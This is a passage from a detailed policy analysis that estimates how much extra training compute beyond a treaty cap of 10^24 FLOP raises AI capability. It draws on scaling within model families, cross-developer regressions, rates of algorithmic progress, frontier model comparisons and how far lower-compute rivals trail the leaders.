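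The third family, Llama 3.1, is the most relevant to a cap of 10^24 FLOP because its models lie on both sides of it. The 8-billion-parameter model took about 0.7 times that amount of compute, the 70-billion-parameter model 6.3 times and the 405-billion-parameter model about 36 times. Between the first two, the ECI score rises from 115 to 125, or 3.2 points per doubling of compute. Between the second and third, it rises only to 129, or 1.4 points per doubling. The family's low average slope therefore comes mainly from the range above 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Just above the cap, its models gained almost as much from extra compute as the older families did.

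### Why the line may bend

Gains also flatten in Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models in six sizes from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Alibaba trained all six on the same number of tokens, compute grows in proportion to parameters, and the gain per doubling of compute falls at every step, from 9.5 ECI points between the two smallest models to 2.6 between the two largest. The smallest model's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 63 to 99, and a general index is a poor fit for specialised models. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the direction agrees with Llama 3.1.

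Part of the bend comes from how developers build such families. They enlarge the model but leave the training text unchanged, although a bigger budget is better spent increasing both. The small models are trained on far more text than their size warrants, so size is their main limitation and enlarging them helps a lot. The largest models are limited more by the amount of text, so enlarging them further helps less.

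Hoffmann's formula for loss gives an idea of how much this matters, assuming that all Llama 3.1 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, the figure in Ruan's data for Llama 3. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters took 8.75 times the compute, but it lowered loss as much as a 17-fold increase split optimally between parameters and data. Moving from 70 to 405 billion took 5.8 times the compute and lowered loss only as much as a 5.2-fold increase split that way. With these adjusted ratios, the gains become 2.5 and 1.5 ECI points per doubling. The adjustment removes nearly half the difference between the two steps, and the rest could be a real decline in returns or noise in the three scores.

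A violator that already splits its compute well between model size and training data at the cap can't gain as much from a larger model as Llama 3.1-8B could. Doubling its compute would add closer to 2.5 points than to 3.2, and 2.5 is slightly below the 2.8 in the conversion table.

### Time horizons in two families

The time horizons in the conversion table assume that a given rise in the index lengthens the time horizon by the same amount whether it comes from extra compute or a better recipe. This needs testing, because Ho's formula comes from comparing models with different recipes, and many of the improvements in METR's data came from new training methods. A better recipe may lengthen the time horizon more than extra compute does.

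Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked at how time horizon relates to training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They wanted to know how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. Their model of research predicts that time horizon is a power law in training compute when the recipe is fixed, so each family should form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

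For most of their 30 data points, they inferred a model's time horizon from its score on another benchmark. They also ran the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR does in its standard evaluations. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted one slope to all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for the different starting levels.

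The lines levelled off at the top here too, and Whitfill and colleagues suspected that the fixed training text was the cause. They replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that would reach the same loss, calculated with Hoffmann's formula. The shared slope then explained 94.9% of the variation.

An appendix gives the slope as about 0.454, apparently from the adjusted fit. Multiplying compute by r then multiplies the time horizon by r^0.454:

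| Compute ratio | Time horizon, Whitfill | Time horizon, Ho with k = 0.12 | Time horizon, Ho with k = 0.168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | × 1.04 | × 1.04 | × 1.06 |
| 1.5 | × 1.20 | × 1.20 | × 1.29 |
| 2 | × 1.37 | × 1.36 | × 1.54 |
| 10 | × 2.8 | × 2.8 | × 4.2 |
| 100 | × 8.1 | × 7.7 | × 17 |

Whitfill's slope nearly matches the 0.44 that Ho's formula gives for Llama 3.1 alone (3.69 × 0.12). The two results are not independent, because both use Llama 3.1 and METR's measure, but they come from different methods. For time horizons, the lower half of the conversion table's range is the more cautious choice. Choosing it changes the estimate little when compute doubles, but by a factor of two when compute increases a hundredfold.

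If a model's error rate at each step fell only as fast as its reducible loss, each doubling of training compute would produce a gain of 11%. Both estimates are at least three times that. Either the models' error rates on these tasks fall faster than the loss does, or larger models are also better at noticing and correcting mistakes.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider their evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the adjusted points still curve slightly. When they allowed the slope to decline as compute grows, the fit improved to 97.2%. If compute grows as slowly as they project, they forecast that AI systems would reach a time horizon of one week two years later than the past trend implies under the straight line, and seven years later under the curve. For a treaty, the straight line is therefore more reliable for compute ratios near 1 than for a violator at a hundred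 times the cap.

### Few families, and old ones

The range of k from 0.12 to 0.20 covers three model families from one company and is not a confidence interval for the next model. Ho and colleagues found the low value for Llama 3.1 suspicious and could not explain it, but they saw no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the average k would be 0.19, and doubling the training compute would add 0.13 units.

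Distillation can lower a measured slope. A developer distils a model by training it on the output of a larger one, so the small model benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total. It then performs better than expected for its compute, which flattens the line through the family. Ho and colleagues and Whitfill and colleagues know of no distillation in the smaller Llama 3.1 models, but they disagree about Qwen 2.5. Ho and colleagues exclude it from their main analysis as distilled, and find a slope of 0.15 when they include it. Whitfill and colleagues chose it partly because they believed distillation played little role in it.

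Training compute varies by a factor of 14 across the LLaMA models, 10 across the Llama 2 models and about 50 across the Llama 3.1 models. The row for 100 times the compute therefore extrapolates beyond the range of every family in the average, and the newest family's curve flattens as compute rises.

Tuning models to do well on benchmarks could hide or imitate an effect of this size. Ho's team estimated capability separately from benchmarks that large developers report and from benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, as much as the gain from doubling compute. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

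Meta and Alibaba released all these models between February 2023 and September 2024, before most developers adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best of them scores 129 on the ECI, more than 30 points below the current leaders. Nobody has published a comparable slope for a recent frontier family, because the companies that train them don't disclose their compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a better recipe might change k and not only the starting level b, but they lacked the data to test this. If a better recipe raises k, the same excess compute would add more capability for a developer with a modern recipe.

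Some newer evidence suggests that the general shape has lasted. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the highest score that open models reach after post-training at each level of pretraining compute. This boundary follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, as expected if capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and Ho's formula describes how capability translates into benchmark scores. Boundaries fitted to earlier models also held for the next generation on four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA, where the share of models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the expected share. But the boundary combines many developers' recipes, and the paper notes that a new kind of recipe could raise it without extra compute.

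## Statistical comparisons across developers

A sample of more than a few model families has to include models from different developers, so a statistical method must separate the effect of compute from the effect of the training recipe. But the larger sample also shows how much models with the same compute differ in capability.

### Compute and test scores in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a leaderboard that the company Hugging Face ran. The team left out reasoning models and fitted one equation to the rest:

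ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log10(compute) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. Models from the same nine-to-twelve-month period share a period term. Ten large companies each have their own developer term, and the smaller developers fall into three groups. The model term is what the other terms don't explain.

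Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.789 to the log-odds, and doubling it adds 0.789 × log10(2) = 0.24. A model at 50% would rise to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.24)), or 56%. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

| Score at the cap | 1.1 times the cap | 1.5 times | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3% | 11% | 12% | 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 53% | 56% | 69% | 83% |
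| 90% | 90.3% | 91% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

The slope's standard error of 0.192 gives a 95% interval from about 0.41 to 1.17, so ten times the compute could take a model from 50% to anywhere between 60% and 76%. The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same base model and so have nearly the same compute. Only 211 base models account for 770 of the leaderboard's entries.

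Larger models seem to gain less from extra compute. Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from the ten large companies by compute and found a slope of 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. With the lower slope, a model at 50% reaches 53.5%, 61% and 72% with 2, 10 and 100 times the compute. Hoffmann's exponent for loss gives almost the same figures. Returns may really decline with size, or errors in the compute estimates for large proprietary models may have flattened the slope.

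### How much recipes differ

The period, developer and model terms can all be converted into compute. A term that adds 0.789 to the log-odds, for example, raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

On this scale, the progress that all developers shared between the first period and the last was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain averaged roughly 3.5-fold a year. The whole gain came before mid-2024, since the period term is 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the last. Among the large companies alone, the shared gain was only about 2.2-fold (10^(0.307/0.885)) and not statistically significant.

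DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Part of Microsoft's advantage may come from uncounted compute, because its Phi models learned largely from text that other models generated. Distilled models also benefit from uncounted compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the older example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. A treaty that counts only the final training run would miss this help from other models.

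Even models from one developer and one period vary widely. Measured in compute, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is 41-fold, or more than five doublings. If these differences follow a bell curve, a model with twice the compute of another from the same developer would score higher only about 63% of the time, so a single score is poor evidence of a violation. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap is 186-fold. Some of this variation comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for programming may do badly on a general test without being badly trained.

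### Why compute can still explain most of the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This is consistent with the large differences between recipes, because compute grew by far more than recipes differ. Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2%. GPT-4.5, the best of the last period, scored 84.6% and took almost 5,000 times as much compute, by the paper's figures.

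The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, more than the whole gain, while shared progress added +0.7 and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's recipes added +0.3. The model term contributed −1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored poorly for an OpenAI model trained with that much compute.

That result is for a 5,000-fold increase in compute, so we can infer little from it about a small violation of the cap. Doubling compute adds only 0.24 to the log-odds, about a third of what shared progress added over the same years.

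The compute figures behind the frontier result are also weak. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5, and the paper relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When the team repeated the analysis without that site's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period, and compute remained the main driver of frontier scores.

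But the paper puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which appears to count all of its 671 billion parameters (6 × 6.71 × 10^11 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25). Counting only the 37 billion that are active for each token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to MIRI's figure for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. With the lower figure, DeepSeek-V3 had about 4 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, not 80 times. At a slope of 0.789, compute would then explain only about a quarter of the improvement between the two, and DeepSeek's efficiency would be well above the regression's estimate of 2.3.

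### The best score at a given amount of compute

For a treaty, the average model matters less than the best one a capable developer could train within the cap. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses about 5,000 existing test results and 2,000 new ones to estimate the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that score is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

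The paper avoids the single best score because it can be misleading. One model built on the small Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. Such an outlier may have been trained on the test questions.

This boundary was stable on MMLU-Pro, which agrees with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that shared progress stopped around mid-2024, although both teams used the same leaderboard. The boundary kept rising on mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These comparisons hold model size fixed but not compute, so longer training accounts for part of both gains.

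Post-training is a likely reason for the difference. Before post-training, models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A cap on pretraining compute would therefore limit what models know more tightly than how well they solve mathematical problems, unless the treaty also limits post-training.

### Separating compute from release date

A simple plot of scores against compute gives larger effects. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that ten times the compute was associated with scores about 12 percentage points higher on GPQA Diamond, for models above 10^24 FLOP, and about 17 points higher on MATH Level 5. At those rates, doubling the compute corresponds to 3.6 more points on GPQA Diamond and 5.1 on MATH Level 5, and 10% more compute corresponds to 0.5 and 0.7. The figures leave out many of the best models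 of the time, such as o1, because their compute was unknown. They also do not adjust for release date, and Denain noted that newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, did better than older ones with the same compute.

Improvements in training recipes can inflate such a slope considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose that recipes also become three times as efficient each year and that every developer moves at the same pace. Each year's models then perform as if they had 15 times the compute of the previous year's, but a plot against compute shows only a fivefold increase. The slope is therefore 68% too steep (ln 15 / ln 5 = 1.68). More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because date and compute would still rise together. Whitfill and colleagues report much the same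 pattern for time horizons, which grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, as did compute.

In practice, some models are trained with much more compute than others of the same age. Mertens's equation uses these differences by comparing models from the same period. Replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth monthly trend barely changed the share of the variation that compute explained.

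Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that these comparisons can still be biased because developers choose how much to spend after seeing how well their recipe works in small experiments. If those with the best recipes also train the largest models, the comparison attributes some of the recipes' benefit to compute and overstates compute's effect. If a good recipe instead lets a developer succeed with a smaller model, the comparison understates compute's effect. In a simulation where efficiency improved by 45% a year, Whitfill estimated 16.5% when the correlation between recipe quality and the amount of training data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Period and developer terms can't remove this bias if a company reserves its biggest budgets for its best ideas. Experiments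 that vary compute while holding the recipe fixed can remove it, and model families come closest to such experiments.

### A compute gap in months of better recipes

If training recipes become g times as efficient each year, a rival who stays at the cap needs 12 × ln(r) / ln(g) months to match a model trained with r times as much compute. Estimates of g differ so much that the number of months can change by a factor of four.

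| Yearly gain in efficiency | 1.1 times the cap | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1 month | 7.6 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 3 weeks | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold | 2 weeks | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 8 days | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 pretraining paper by Anson Ho and several co-authors, and is the one MIRI cites in its treaty proposal. The sixfold estimate converts Ho and colleagues' yearly gain of 0.3 index units into compute, using their average slope k (e^(0.3/0.168) = 6). Their estimates range from 2 to 50 across model families. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the two highest figures.

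For each level of capability, MIRI found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median rate across levels was a 16-fold drop in compute a year, and an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most was 60-fold. The data cover 2023 to 2025 and include gains from post-training, which the 2024 paper left out. But each line rests on few models, and the results can be absurd. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold drop every month would be 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, over a year. MIRI expected a 20-fold drop in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

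The low estimates may also be wrong, and could be either too high or too low. The 2024 paper inferred from historical models that additional training data helps much less than controlled experiments show. Whitfill calculates that this could have inflated the paper's estimated rate of progress about ninefold. If so, the threefold yearly gain would shrink to 13% (3^(1/9) = 1.13), and a rival would need almost six years to make up for a doubling. He calls this a first-pass argument, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. A direct comparison suggests faster progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, and from this Epoch AI derives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The author's overall guess, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, a rival would take between two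 months and a year to make up for a doubling.

MIRI's figures measure how fast the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. This catch-up rate is the relevant one for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because stronger models already exist and a rival could learn from their output. It would overstate the pace of progress if the treaty also restricted research on algorithms or the use of larger models to train smaller ones.

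### Whether better recipes help large budgets more

The table assumes that a better recipe multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with small language models, comparing LSTMs, the standard design before 2017, with Transformers, which have since replaced them. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Later refinements of the Transformer helped by about the same factor at every scale.

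The team extended these curves to the compute of typical 2023 models and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The move to Transformers and the better split between parameters and data that Hoffmann's team discovered together account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both give larger gains at high compute, so at 10^16 FLOP the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

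This could increase a violator's advantage. By the paper's exponent for Transformers, reaching the lower loss takes about 27 times as much compute as reaching the higher one, or 4.8 doublings. Over that range, the benefit of switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew 3.7-fold, or about 30% per doubling. If a violator with twice the capped compute and a rival at the cap had both switched, the violator's lead would have grown from 2-fold to about 2.6-fold, measured in LSTM compute. Another invention whose benefit grows with compute in this way would increase a violator's lead by the same amount today, while an ordinary refinement would leave it at 2-fold.

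A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that lets rivals catch up. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute may have this effect because researchers can overlook ideas whose benefits appear only at large scale. A violator's lead would then last longer than the table suggests.

However, the estimate for 2023 extrapolates across several orders of magnitude of compute from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Another version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the total as 6,930-fold, about twice as much. Epoch AI adds that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

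Evidence from larger models is mixed. On MATH Level 5, the best attainable score among newly tested models rose mainly at the high-compute end, which is consistent with new recipes favouring large budgets. When Mertens and colleagues let the effect of compute vary over time, the slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. At the later slope, doubling compute would raise the score of a model at 50% by 6 points, compared with just under 5 at the earlier one, but the increase in slope is too small to distinguish from chance.

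## Successive frontier models and rivals with less compute

If the slope measured within model families also holds at the frontier, it should roughly account for the capability gains between successive leading models and for how far rivals with less compute fall behind. The training recipe varies in both comparisons, but both involve the kind of model a treaty would cover, and some of these models took ten times as much compute as the largest Llama.

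### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of every model below except GPT-3, whose figure is calculated from its published size and amount of training text. The index scores are from September 2026.

| Model | Developer and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3.15 × 10^23 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.2 |
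| Grok-2 | xAI, August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Confident | 130.8 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |

Compute alone should add 4.0 × ln(r) ECI points, given the average slope of 0.168 and 23.8 ECI points per index unit. The next table compares this prediction with the actual gain.

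| Step | Compute ratio | Years between | ECI gain | Gain predicted from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 67 | almost 3 | no score for GPT-3 | 17 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 18 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 12.4 | −7.0 |
| Grok-2 to Grok 3 | 12 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 1.4 |

The index starts with models from 2023, so GPT-3 has no score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 and scores 136.8, ten points above GPT-4. This suggests that five years of better training recipes improved capability more than the 67-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

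The step from Grok-2 to Grok 3 is the cleanest test of the slope, because xAI multiplied its compute by 12 in half a year, which left little time for training recipes to improve. The gain of 8.3 points is close to the prediction. But if recipes improved at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, about 7 points a year, they contributed 3.6 points and compute only 4.7, half the predicted amount. The result is similar for the larger Llama 3.1 models, where each doubling of compute added 1.4 points, so a 12-fold increase would add 5. A single comparison between two Grok models is weak evidence, but it suggests that the slope is flatter above 10^25 FLOP.

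### Compute and recipes in GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4 by almost exactly the amount the slope predicts for the extra compute. But two years of better training recipes should have added another 14 points, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the slope than it appears.

Recipes had certainly improved by then. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, was trained with 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's compute, but scored 7 points higher. Going by the slope, that much less compute should have put it 7 points below GPT-4, so its recipe was worth about 14 points. With the same recipe and 112 times the compute, GPT-4.5 should have scored about 152, but it scored 138. The flatter slope from Llama 3.1's upper range lowers the expected score to 143, which removes most of the shortfall. The rest could have several causes, such as OpenAI settling its recipe long before the release or DeepSeek training on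 the output of stronger models.

The blogger tmychow judges GPT-4.5 more favourably in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. He fitted benchmark scores to compute across eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, then extended the lines to GPT-4.5, which landed on or above them. On the index, GPT-4.5 scored 8.7 points higher than Llama 3.1-405B with ten times the compute, close to the predicted 9.2. GPT-4.5 therefore looks normal by the standard of the Llama models, though disappointing next to DeepSeek-V3, and how much of its gain one credits to compute depends on which training recipe one takes as typical for the time.

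The compute ratio is also in doubt, since GPT-4.5 had between 3 and 190 times the compute of GPT-4, depending on the source. An earlier list by Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the figure in the table. Epoch AI inferred this from the model's benchmark scores, so the estimate can't be used to test how scores depend on compute. The method is also off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, describing the project as "aiming for another 10x jump". Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

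Time horizons have the same problem. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 forum post, plots METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's compute estimates and finds that ten times the compute goes with tasks about five times as long. For OpenAI's GPT models alone, the factor is 3.2, from only four data points. The factor of five is probably too high, because the estimates with a fixed recipe were 2.8 and 4.2. The post's author agrees that it is probably too high, noting that Qwen2-72B took about the same compute as GPT-3.5 but handles much longer tasks.

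### Why GPT-5 scored higher with less compute

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points with about a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training. Until September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive, and Epoch AI's rough estimate is that they let a developer cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training that uses these methods matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training without them.

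OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 and had both advantages, but Epoch AI believes OpenAI lacked the time. Reasoning training needs many experiments and specially designed data, both of which take longer with a large model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. So it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

By the slope, a tenfold saving in compute corresponds to 9 points. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5, after allowing for its smaller budget, is 19 points (12.4 + 7.0), so reasoning training explains about half of that. Another reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4 points higher than GPT-4.5 with less than a tenth of the compute. Anthropic released it three days before GPT-4.5.

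These figures count only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, including experiments, than GPT-4.5. An inspector who counted only final runs would have seen a sixfold fall in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and missed the growth in research spending.

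This kind of comparison isn't possible for the closed models of 2026, because the companies don't publish their training compute. Estimating it from test scores doesn't work for reasoning models, which also use extra compute when they answer. Epoch AI lists no compute figure for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in September 2026 its summary of key findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

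Estimates of companies' chip fleets don't fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had about 0.6 million, the fewest of the five American developers covered, yet it has the largest known training run.

### Rivals with a tenth of the compute

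Many developers compete with far less compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways such rivals might make up a tenfold compute gap through efficiency.

Epoch AI expects the leaders, if anyone, to have the advantage in inventing better methods. Scarce compute does encourage rivals to use it efficiently, and DeepSeek has produced several well-known techniques. But testing new methods takes compute, and the leaders pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

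Rivals could also reproduce what the leaders have invented. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months. It scored 80 on the main accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half as much compute. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. But a rival that learns a method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders can copy rivals too, especially from open models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were easy.

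The third way is distillation from the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek passed R1's reasoning ability to smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The compute saved varies by test. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and by several orders of magnitude on the MATH benchmark. For broad ability, Epoch AI's best guess is a several-fold saving, though the evidence is thin. Distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling knowledge, and developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

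Epoch AI concludes that these methods narrow a tenfold gap but probably don't close it. Pairs of models with estimated compute allow a rough check on that judgement:

| Rival | Leader | Leader's compute divided by rival's | Rival's delay | ECI gap | Gap predicted from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 10 | 1 month | 3.0 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Grok 4 | 104 | 2 weeks | 2.1 | 19 |
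| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 11 | 6 months | 1.8 | 10 |

All three gaps are much smaller than compute alone would produce. R1's gap is 6 points smaller, which is equivalent to a nearly fivefold difference in compute. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the equivalent difference is sevenfold, or about threefold after allowing for half a year of general progress in training recipes. Both figures are consistent with a several-fold saving in compute. Grok 4 is a poor comparison because Epoch AI thinks xAI's models are inefficient for their size.

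The comparison between R1 and o1 is the best known of the three and also one of the weakest. The figure of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added little compute. In separate work, Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's compute at between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the bottom of that range is right, o1 had only 2.5 times R1's compute, and the slope predicts a gap of 3.7 points. The actual gap was 3.0, so R1's success would need no special explanation.

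### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI also found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese model trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, and that no Chinese model took the lead.

A rival's measured lag depends on which leading model one counts from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that counting from the nearest leading model weaker than the rival overstates the lag, and counting from the nearest stronger one understates it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came out four months after o1-preview, which it beat, and one month after o1, which it didn't match.

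Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 give a more recent estimate of the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July. GPT-5.3 Codex had scored 156.2 in February and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March, so K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. The fitted trend for leading models passed 157.3 in early February, which gives about five months. K3 was 5 points below the best American model when it came out. No Chinese model in the data had overtaken K3 by 1 September, so the lag was growing again.

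Open-weight models are in a similar position, partly because most leading Chinese models are open. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the lag at four months, up from three in their organisation's 2025 analysis, and the average gap since January 2026 at 8 ECI points. These figures don't fit together well, because at 14 points a year, 8 points take about seven months. Kimi K2.6, the open model from April 2026, came out five months after the first closed model that outscored it. A lag of four to seven months is a safer summary than four.

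Some measures make the gap look even smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference between the top models, from Stanford University's AI Index. Converting such a percentage into months or compute requires knowing how fast the underlying score rises. A percentage difference on the ECI would be meaningless because the index's zero point is arbitrary.

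### Does a small lag mean that compute matters little?

If a rival with a tenth of the compute is only some months behind, that is roughly the lag the slope predicts. Ten times the compute adds 9 points, and the frontier gains that much in eight months at its rate of 14 points a year. The lag is short because the frontier moves fast, so it doesn't show that a tenfold violation of the cap would matter little.

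The eight-month prediction assumes that the rival's recipe is as good as the leader's, which is a strong assumption about a company with a tenth of the compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs or serving users. If those experiments produce better recipes, a rival that runs fewer of them should fall behind both because its recipe is worse and because its final run is smaller. Chinese developers seem to have only the second disadvantage, and in the pairs above they trail by less than the smaller run alone would predict.

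Copying is the most plausible reason that rivals come close without taking the lead, and the savings that Epoch AI attributes to distillation are about the right size. Compute still appears to matter, because larger models within a family clearly outscore smaller ones and no developer with a small budget has reached the frontier. The role of copying isn't proven, since nobody outside these companies knows how much they trained on other models' output. Rivals may also owe more to their own inventions than Epoch AI thinks.

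### When nobody trains openly above the cap

If every visible developer obeys the cap, any developer training above it is doing so in secret. It can't sell access to its model or publish its methods without risking exposure, so rivals have no outputs to train on and no methods to reproduce. They may not even learn that a new ability is achievable. The violator can still copy whatever compliant developers publish, so copying would help the side with more compute, whereas today it helps the side with less.

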